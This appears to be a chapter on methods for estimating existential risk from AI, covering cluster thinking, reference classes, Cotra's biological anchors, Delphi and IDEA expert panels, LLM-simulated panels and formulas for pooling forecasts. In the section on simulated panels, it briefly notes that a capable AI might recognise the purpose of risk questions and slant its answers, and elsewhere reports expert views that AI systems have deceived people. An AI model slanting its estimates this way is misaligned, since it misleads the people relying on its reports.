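Sometimes a forecaster has several lines of reasoning that support different conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways to handle this in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model, makes a best guess on each question in it, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of each according to how robust it seems. Karnofsky uses "robustness" to mean roughly the chance that a conclusion would survive more information and thought, which is close to what Keynes meant by weight.

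Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then reduces each estimate to account for doubts. The vaccination estimate is halved twice, which leaves a quarter of it. The space estimate is cut by 95%, 75%, 80% and another 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. Space research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, and someone who values the distant future could easily arrive at one that high. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of space research and weighs it against the stronger evidence for vaccination. To a cluster thinker, a shaky argument that a cause is 100,000 times better than another has no more influence than a shaky argument that it is ten times better.

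Karnofsky gives several reasons to expect better decisions from weighing whole arguments against each other. One missing or badly estimated input can ruin a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson supported paying to have one's body frozen after death with ten propositions, giving each a probability of 50–80%. Karnofsky points out that if just one of those probabilities should have been 0.001%, the calculation would be useless. He also compares the reasoner to a drunk person who has found a clever argument for jumping from a height. That person would do better to follow a fixed rule against extreme actions than to adjust the argument for drunkenness, because they would make the adjustment with the same impaired judgement.

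Karnofsky was writing about decisions, and he warned that cluster thinking does not turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. Applying cluster thinking to a forecast, for example by capping the likelihood ratio of any one argument, goes further than he did. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1%, has four familiar considerations with ratios of 1/2, and meets an unusual argument that seems to have a ratio of 100. The table compares the resulting estimate with the correct one, both if the unusual argument deserves its ratio and if it is worthless.

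| | Estimate without a cap | Estimate with a cap of 10 | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio really is 100 | 5.9% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| The ratio should be 1 | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The cap reduces a hundredfold error to a tenfold one if the argument is worthless, but creates a tenfold error if it is right. That second error is a particular worry with AI, because any argument for an unprecedented event will look unusual. Karnofsky says he has made this kind of mistake. He at first resisted several ideas that he later thought extremely important, including concerns about global catastrophic risks. They looked to him like naive chains of logic, and he underestimated how much work had gone into them.

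The soundness formula already limits an argument with a 10% chance of being sound to adding at most ten percentage points to an estimate, however extreme its conclusion. Such an argument could still raise an estimate from 0.5% to about 10%, whereas an equally doubtful argument that catastrophe is impossible would lower it only to 0.45%. This difference is justified, though it may look unfair to the reassuring argument, because a one in ten chance of a 50% risk amounts to a 5% risk. For a probability, then, a separate cap mainly guards against forecasters who overestimate soundness, and it makes sense only to the extent that they do.

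Karnofsky would keep explicit chains for generating new ideas and finding out exactly where people disagree, which he thinks they do better, and would use cluster thinking mainly for the final choice. When someone finds no fault with an argument but still gives it little weight, he says its proponent can try to make it more robust, by supporting its inputs better or by reaching the same conclusion through a different kind of reasoning. A forecaster who uses a cap should be willing to raise it in response.

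### Many weak arguments

Jonah Sinick, who had worked at GiveWell, also favors reaching a conclusion by several routes. In *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument* (2013), he argues that people who rely on a single strong argument have unstable views, because each new piece of evidence can overturn them. He would rather rely on many independent weak arguments, which can together justify a high probability.

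The arithmetic supports him if the arguments are independent. Six arguments that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 have the same combined force as one with a ratio of 64, and either would raise a probability of 50% to about 98%. If one of the six turns out to be worthless, the probability falls only to about 97%, whereas losing the single strong argument would return it to 50%.

In the comments on *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*, a reader disagreed with the post and argued that a few strong arguments are more reliable than many weak ones. Weak arguments are easy to invent for a conclusion one already likes, and people who mostly meet others with the same opinion will hear many weak arguments for it and few against it. Suppose there are ten arguments on each side, each favoring its side by 2 to 1, so that they cancel out. Someone who has heard six from one side and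 one from the other would calculate a combined ratio of 32 to 1. People who work on AI risk and people who work at AI companies both have reason to wonder which arguments they haven't heard.

A later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, by Steven Giddings and Mangano, shows how much independent arguments can add. They first argued from several physical theories that any black hole the collider made would quickly decay. A black hole that did not decay would be dangerous only if it could rapidly lose its electric charge, which seems physically unlikely. If it could lose its charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or belong to a type that would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would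 be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the true figure would be higher, but the third relies on observations of stars that the first does not use.

The arguments about AI are much less independent of each other, as AI Impacts' list showed. Before treating many weak arguments as strong evidence, a forecaster should ask whether a single discovery would defeat most of them. If one obviously would, such as a demonstration that advanced AI systems will not pursue goals of their own, the collection is closer to one strong argument than to many weak ones.

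### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to get a starting probability. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the sceptics tended to start from the slow pace of change, while the concerned participants tended to start from the fate of species that had met a more intelligent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the history of technology gives a risk of 0.1% and the history of species gives 30%. A forecaster who thinks both histories are relevant can average the two numbers.

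| Weight on technologies | Weight on species | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 15% |

Someone who uses only the history of technology gives the species class a weight of zero, perhaps without noticing. Raising that weight to 1% makes the starting probability four times as high. At a weight of 10%, the starting probability is 3.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the species class. So two people who both say that AI is mostly like earlier technologies may start with very different probabilities, and the arguments they consider afterwards may never close the gap.

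Forecasters also have to choose among the cases within each class. Electricity and computers spread with few regulations, while governments have kept tight control over nuclear power and human cloning. Some species, such as rats and pigeons, have done well alongside humans. The fact that no technology has ever killed everyone is weak evidence that technology is safe, since nobody would be around to notice if one had. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same problem in the collider analysis.

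A forecaster's choice of reference class depends on whether future AI systems will behave more like tools or more like a rival species, which is close to what divided the two camps in Field's survey. Counting past cases cannot settle the choice, so it requires a judgement about AI. A forecaster who starts partly from the history of species has therefore already counted some of the "second species" argument on AI Impacts' list.

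### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra had to choose between reference classes when she wrote a long draft report for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She was forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, not whether it would cause a catastrophe, so people can already check some of her inputs. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, meaning that it would make the economy double in size about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

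Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and when someone would be able to afford it. No such system existed to measure, so she used the human brain as a guide. There are several ways to count the computation that went into producing a brain, and she gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists her hypotheses, or "anchors", in its summary *Grokking Bioanchors*.

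| What the training computation would resemble | Central estimate (arithmetic operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The work of one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a neural network with the processing power of a brain (three versions) | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| The same, but with only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| The work of all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
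| Much more than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She gave the first anchor only 5%, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Another reason was that it implied a substantial chance that systems trained on as much computation as AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, would be transformative, and AlphaStar clearly was not. She reduced the genome anchor's weight somewhat because machine-learning systems do not look much like genomes. After adding forecasts of computing prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms, she put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Karnofsky, who had argued for limiting the influence of any single model, wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found this forecast the most informative, with some caveats.

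Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound because the computation inside brains was a poor guide to how people would build AI, and averaging several irrelevant numbers would not produce a relevant one. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) defends this objection. Averaging makes sense when several methods measure the same thing with random error, or when one of several plausible options must be true. It doesn't help if the process that generated the options is not grounded in reality. The post cites the evolution anchor as a sign of this, because more than 90% of the computation in it comes from nematode worms, which have little to do with how humans evolved.

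The blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. One example was the speed at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years.

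That guess turned out to be the biggest known error. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses John Crox's comparison of Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Even the 16-month halving she started from would have implied growth of only 68% a year. She was roughly right about spending and hardware prices. Overall, she expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

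The date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. GPT-3, the most advanced AI in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If that number grew 3.6-fold per year, it would reach 10³³ in 18 years. At 10.7-fold, it would take less than ten. By comparison, a tenfold error in the amount of computation required would shift the date by less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate.

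According to Alexander, the weights on the anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel and removing all but the most plausible barely changes the estimates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that absurd estimates on both sides, even if they cancel, should make people suspicious of the ones in the middle. That is a fair criticism of the process, but it doesn't explain the error Crox found. Spreading weight over rival models only protects a forecaster against errors that the models do not share. Cotra let the limit on total algorithmic progress vary between the anchors, but she expected slow progress for all of them, so changing the weights would not have corrected the growth rate.

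Using a range of growth rates instead of a single path would have helped. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating key inputs as fixed values, which made it overconfident. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

Cotra's own views changed quickly. In 2020 she put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 15%. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised it to 35%, roughly tripling the odds, and put the chance by 2050 at 60%. One of her main reasons, which was not part of the original model, was that she had come to think an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world, even if it could not yet do other kinds of science.

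Later forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that in January 2026 Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could automate coding was early 2032 and Daniel Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier that April, after seeing faster progress than they expected. Their milestone is narrower than Cotra's, so their dates are not directly comparable with hers.

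Alexander's judgement that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late relies on forecasts like these. When he calls a recalculated date of 2030 a good match, he is comparing it with current opinion. Measured data have shown her growth rates to be wrong, but the anchors have not had a comparable test, because nobody yet knows how much computation transformative AI will need.

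## Collecting judgements from a group

Cotra chose the weights for her anchors by herself, and most of her known error came from a growth rate she had spent little time on. A group might have caught the mistake if one member had known better and the others had listened. But people in groups often defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. Organisers have developed several procedures to prevent this, though the results still depend on how they word the question and whom they invite to answer it.

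### Delphi rounds

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe its usual form:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons, without consulting the others.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates, the main points of disagreement and the reasons behind unusual answers.
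3. The experts revise their estimates or keep them.
4. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle.

Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a famous colleague. Written reasons also help clear up disagreements that exist only because people read the question differently. The method is slow, though. A study with three rounds usually takes three or four months, and a safety assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years.

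The summary can also put pressure on people by showing them where the middle of the group is. Suppose four experts say 1% and a fifth says 20%. If the fifth comes down to 1% because the others have pointed out a mistake, the panel's estimates have improved, but if she does so because she feels exposed, the panel may have lost its only useful information. The final estimates are the same in both cases, so only the written reasons can show which happened.

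### 272 experts on 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The experts judged the severity of 24 AI risks, but each expert rated only risks in their own field, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

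For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new precautions, then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
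|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These percentages are much higher than most estimates of existential risk, mainly because the bar for a catastrophe is much lower. More than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy would each count. The percentages cannot be added together, because one disaster could fall under several of the risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

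After the three rounds, most experts expected substantial harm, but they still disagreed sharply, mainly about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems with conflicting goals, than about risks like cybercrime. Before the last round, the experts saw one another's comments on conflicting goals. Some thought that AI systems had already shown they could deceive people, and that developers had not widely adopted suitable controls. Others thought that AI had no goals of its own. Field's survey had found much the same split between people who saw AI as a tool and people who saw it as an agent.

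The experts also rated, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it (a supplement gives 50% instead of 60%). Where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues consider the disputes about vulnerability largely factual and those about responsibility largely moral, so more evidence would help with the first but not much with the second.

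The survey form may have made opinions look more settled than they were. To save time, it filled in each expert's previous answers at the start of a new round, so the easiest choice was to leave them unchanged. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi could not, but the eight-week project with sceptical and concerned forecasters gives little reason to expect this for AI risk.

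### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi that lets the experts talk to each other. The experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then discuss their answers as a group, and each gives a second, private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula, so the group doesn't have to agree.

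Each expert gives the lowest plausible value of a quantity, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for a range is meant to reduce overconfidence, and the confidence level is needed to interpret the range. An expert who gives a range of 5–15% with 50% confidence is much less certain than one who gives the same range with 90% confidence.

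Open discussion clears up misunderstandings faster than written summaries, but it also brings back some of the social pressure that Delphi was designed to avoid. One persuasive speaker can shift several people's second estimates. Collecting those estimates in private only helps people who still disagree after the discussion.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to fill in models of the damage that criminals could do with AI. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk, and have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. Their basic model multiplies four factors:

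annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes $2 million of damage, so the groups cause about $20 million of damage a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of success to 15%, the damage would triple to $60 million. The model splits the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it undetected.

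The experts start from estimates of the risk without AI. They then consider about five tasks, in order of difficulty, from a test of AI systems' hacking skills. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably do, and estimate the chance that a group of criminals with access to that system would succeed at a given step. Their answers link test scores to real damage, so the organisers can estimate the effect of a new AI system from its score without calling the panel back. Experienced superforecasters join the discussions to question the specialists' reasoning.

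A computer then combines the estimates by drawing thousands of random values from the ranges. It takes all the values in each draw from the same expert, so it does not mix the answers of people who disagree, unlike Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's chain, which did.

Choosing how finely to divide the model is difficult. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who judge very narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, so that the combined estimate describes no attack that could really happen. A risk modeller who took part in the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* worried instead that broad questions leave even more room for different scenarios, having found that experts often read even very narrow questions differently. An organiser can check whether experts are imagining different scenarios by asking them to write down what they have in mind.

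Completing one such model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues believe the method would also work for loss of control over AI, but that would be a much harder test. Experts on cyberattacks can start from thousands of real incidents, whereas loss of control has no baseline level of risk without AI to compare with and no past case to show which steps belong in the model.

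### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also asked people to estimate, discuss and estimate again. It added prizes, and it brought together two groups that were likely to disagree. The 169 participants went through four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts and explained them alone.
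2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade one another.
4. Each team read another team's summary of its arguments, and the participants gave their final forecasts.

In the first stage, participants recorded what they thought before anyone could influence them. In the second, each side developed its case before meeting the other, and in the fourth, teams saw arguments that they might have missed. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations and for accurate forecasts on questions that would be answered within a few years. Since nobody could score the forecasts for 2100, they rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

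The table gives the final median probabilities by 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
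| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts gave higher probabilities in every row, but the source of the disagreement varied. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For AI, the result was roughly a fifth to a quarter for both groups, which suggests they mainly disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was in the first place. For engineered pathogens, it was one in three for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters. AI experts and pathogen experts would therefore need quite different arguments to bring the superforecasters closer to their views.

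Neither side persuaded the other, despite the prizes. Karger and colleagues think this may be partly because people test their beliefs less carefully when they will never be proved wrong. As evidence, they point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years. But those participants might also have given such forecasts because they sincerely expected the danger to come late.

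A tournament also tends to lose people who find it tedious or would rather spend their time on other things, and those who stay may not be typical. If the prizes reward predicting other people's answers, participants can do well by learning the group's opinion without learning anything about AI.

### Too few suitable experts

All these procedures need people who understand the subject. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought that useful estimates require knowledge of both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and that few people have both. Superforecasters could fill some of the gaps, but nobody knows how well they can judge technical questions, such as how much a new AI skill would help at one stage of a cyberattack.

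Some organisers recruit both subject experts and generalist forecasters. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics caused by people. The median expert put the annual risk of one that killed 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI systems had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Virologists could answer this second question without forecasting when AI would reach that level, which is outside their speciality.

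### Language models as panellists

A cheaper option is to replace the experts with copies of a language model, each instructed to answer as a particular kind of specialist. Murray and colleagues averaged the answers of five such simulated experts, including an experienced tester of companies' defences.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly. They used published scores of AI systems on three tests of hacking skill, hid one score at a time, and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulated the experts, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining scores.

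Most of this skill came from recognising the AI systems by name. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and the tests, the correlation between the estimates and the true scores dropped from 0.97 to −0.22 on one test and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. This shows that the simulated experts used relevant knowledge. But they were filling a gap in a table of similar cases, and no such table exists for existential catastrophes. They were also overconfident, since the ranges they called plausible contained the true score only 39–80% of the time, depending on the test.

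Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated and human panels agreed on most quantities. They differed most on long-range forecasts and on open-ended numbers, where the human panels were also least certain. An estimate of existential risk by 2100 is more like those questions than the ones where the panels agreed.

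One clear advantage of simulated panels is that an organiser can run them again. In one of the cyberattack studies, the simulated experts gave consistently different answers from the human ones. Their written reasoning showed that the question was ambiguous, so Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with clearer wording, which removed the discrepancy. Few organisers could afford to rerun a human panel. The best current use for a simulated panel may be to test questions before putting them to human experts.

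Averaging the answers of five simulated experts usually improves a forecast less than averaging those of five people, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If five forecasters make errors of similar size, averaging their answers cuts the typical error to about 45% of its original size when the errors are independent, but only to about 96% when they have a correlation of 0.9. Close agreement within a simulated panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right.

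Jackson and colleagues add that it is circular to rely on AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI. A more capable system might recognise the questions' purpose and slant its answers. Officials may also be unwilling to act on a simulated panel's estimate, even if it is as accurate as a human panel's. The workshop participants did not want to rule out simulated panels, because there are so few human experts, but thought the panels needed much more testing and human supervision.

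### Percentages or odds

The form of the question can greatly change the answer. In surveys of the American public, the Forecasting Research Institute compared people who gave the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage with people who gave it as "1 in X". The median answer was a few per cent in the first format and less than one in a million in the second. This difference, a factor of more than 10,000, is far larger than the gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters.

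Many people probably treat 1% as the smallest number they can give. Someone who thinks a risk is tiny may write "1%" in one survey and "1 in 10 million" in another, but mean the same thing by both. People who answered in odds also saw examples of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning, which may have lowered their answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the format and how much from the examples. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, since most of these people had presumably never put a number on the risk before.

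Practised forecasters are probably less sensitive to the format. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so at least half of them gave answers well below 1%. An organiser can still reduce the problem by showing each answer in both forms, so someone who types 0.4% also sees "1 in 250". Any examples should include fairly common events as well as very rare ones.

Saeri and colleagues' format may have raised the answers. An expert who had no idea what would happen and divided the 100 points evenly among the five levels of harm would put 20% on catastrophe. The averages for the two highest risks were 21.5% and 21%. This may be a coincidence, and other risks had much lower averages. But the fault-tree experiments showed that the number of branches affects how people divide probability, so the study is worth repeating with three levels, or with separate levels for a million deaths and for extinction.

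### Who is invited

People who think a risk is serious are more likely to study it, so a panel of experts on that risk tends to give higher estimates than the wider field would. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 put the risk at 20% and 800 put it at 1%. Their average is 4.8%. If 40% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others specialise in the risk, there will be 80 specialists from each group, with an average of 10.5%. If the worried specialists are also three times as likely as the others to accept an invitation to a panel, the panel's average will be about 15%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

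The specialists might instead have become worried by studying good evidence, and the link Field found between familiarity and concern fits either explanation. Selection can also work in the other direction. People who expect AI to go well may be more likely to take jobs building it, so a panel of engineers from AI companies could lean towards optimism.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may have been more worried than experts in general. Of the 826 people they approached directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and others volunteered through a public form. Experts also rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the ones they worry about most. But specialists do not always rank their own subject highest. Excessive reliance on AI came only twentieth in the severity ratings, but eighth when all 272 experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list.

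The audience at a Harvard talk on AI risk shows how strong self-selection can be. Of the 89 people Kestin and Soares surveyed, 93% agreed before the talk that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority. The group's median estimate of the risk was already 50%, and it rose to 70% afterwards. The median rose much more than the average, so the apparent effect of the talk depends on which figure one reports. People also became more confident in their estimates, and those whose estimates rose more tended to gain more confidence.

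Every Delphi study begins with a briefing, and a one-sided briefing could affect a panel as the talk affected newcomers in that audience. An organiser can check for this by asking the experts for estimates before and after they read the briefing. To check for selection bias, the organiser can ask people for a rough estimate when inviting them, then compare the estimates of those who join with those of people who decline. This comparison misses anyone who ignores the invitation, and people who consider the whole subject absurd are especially likely to ignore it.

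## Combining a group's numbers into one

After a panel's last round, the organiser has a list of probabilities, but most readers will want a single number. If the members roughly agree, the formula used to combine their estimates hardly matters. But estimates of existential risk from AI can differ a thousandfold, and then the choice of formula can change the result more than weeks of discussion can.

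### Four rules and one panel

Suppose five people put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The simplest way to pool these numbers is the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Another is the median, the middle number when they are in order. A third is the geometric mean of odds, which Bates used for his simulations. The organiser converts each probability to odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

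o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

This is the same as averaging the log-odds. The pooled odds convert back to a probability of o/(1 + o).

Under the fourth rule, extremizing, the organiser then raises the pooled odds to a power a, usually greater than 1. This multiplies the log-odds by a and moves the probability further from 50%. The table uses a power of 1.5. Its last two columns show what happens if one person gives a more extreme answer.

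| Rule | Original panel | Lowest answer 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | Highest answer 95% instead of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 24.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The person who said 60% contributes 70% of the arithmetic mean, which would be 12% even if the other four had all said zero. The geometric mean is more sensitive to a very confident sceptic, and a single answer of zero would bring it down to zero. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project answered 0.0001%, or one in a million. Few people can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, yet changing one answer from the first to the second would cut this panel's geometric mean to about a quarter of its value. The median avoids both problems, but it also stays the same if the person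 at either end has discovered something important.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns of a similar problem when experts estimate quantities. Huge errors seem to be so common that the average may never settle, however many experts are included. One person can shift an arithmetic mean of probabilities only so far because a probability can't be higher than 1, but log-odds have no limit in either direction, so one extreme forecast can shift their mean by any amount.

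### Shared and private evidence

The right way to combine a panel's numbers depends on how much evidence its members share. Suppose five people all start at 1%, and each then learns something with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of catastrophe, which raises their estimate to 2%. If they all read the same report, the group's answer should also be 2%. If they each found an independent piece of evidence, the combined ratio is 2⁵, or 32, and the answer should be about 24%.

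The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 2% whether the forecasters' evidence is shared or private. They work well if it is shared, but lose most of the evidence's force if it is private. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found something similar in geopolitical forecasting tournaments (*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*). Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods, such as prediction markets, also extracted more information from the forecasters.

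Extremizing can make up for unshared evidence, but in this example the usual formula makes the answer worse. With a power of 1.5, it turns 2% into 0.3%. The evidence moved everyone up from 1%, while the formula moves the pooled estimate away from 50%, and therefore down. An alternative is to move it away from the group's starting point:

pooled log-odds = b + a × (m − b)

Here b is the log-odds of the starting probability and m is the average of the members' log-odds. If b corresponds to 1%, then a = 1 gives the right answer for fully shared evidence and a = 5 for five independent pieces. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, likewise recommend moving the average away from the outcome's overall mean, which for a yes-or-no question is how often the event happens.

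The starting point matters a great deal here. Extremizing the original panel's geometric mean away from 50% lowers it from 4.4% to 1.0%, but extremizing it by the same factor away from 1% raises it to 8.9%. To choose between these results, the organiser has to know what probability the members started from, and the dispute over reference classes shows they may not have started from the same one.

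*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the average of a group's forecasts is often too close to 50%. One reason is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best available estimate is 99%, an error can raise someone's forecast by at most one percentage point but can lower it by many, so the average ends up too low. This does not affect the median in the same way. The other reason is that people who know they are missing information keep their forecasts closer to 50%. Someone may rightly say 60% on the evidence they have, but if many people say 60% for different reasons, the group as a whole has grounds for much more confidence.

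In Baron and colleagues' model, people who are unsure move their estimates towards 50%. That is plausible for a question such as who will win a close election. Someone unsure about human extinction might do the same, but might equally move towards zero because extinction has never happened. In the second case, extremizing away from 50% would push the estimate even closer to zero, adding to the effect of their uncertainty instead of reversing it.

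### Adding up and updating

The arithmetic mean has the advantage that the averaged probabilities still sum correctly. Suppose Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems that escape control at 9%, from people misusing AI at 1%, and of neither at 90%. Ben swaps the first two figures, so both think the chance of some catastrophe is 10%. Averaging their answers gives 5%, 5% and 90%, and the chances of the two kinds of catastrophe still add up to 10%.

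If the organiser takes the geometric mean of odds for each outcome separately, the results are about 3.1%, 3.1% and 90%, which add up to only about 96%. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to the method for this reason. The organiser can scale the numbers up to 100%, but the result still depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Pooling all three outcomes together, with scaling, puts the total chance of catastrophe at 6.25%, while pooling only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" puts it at 10%.

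The geometric mean of the odds has a different advantage, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. If everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio of a new piece of evidence, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose two people at 1% and 20% both give the evidence a ratio of 5. Their pooled estimate rises from 4.8% to 20%, whichever step comes first. With the arithmetic mean, they get 30% if they update first and 37% if they average first.

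This is not necessarily a fault of the arithmetic mean. The person at 20% finds evidence of danger less surprising, so the evidence is also a reason to trust that person more. If the organiser raises that person's weight from 50% to 63%, as Bayes' rule requires when one of the two must be right, both orders give 37%. The arithmetic mean suits a group in which one person's whole view is right and nobody knows whose. The geometric mean is easier to defend when each person has part of the evidence and all agree on how to interpret it.

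Suppose one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in a million, which would make the bridge seem safe to cross. But if each engineer is equally likely to be right, the chance of collapse is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, about 25%. Many disputes over AI risk are like this one, because they concern whether a whole line of argument is sound.

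### Scores on ordinary questions

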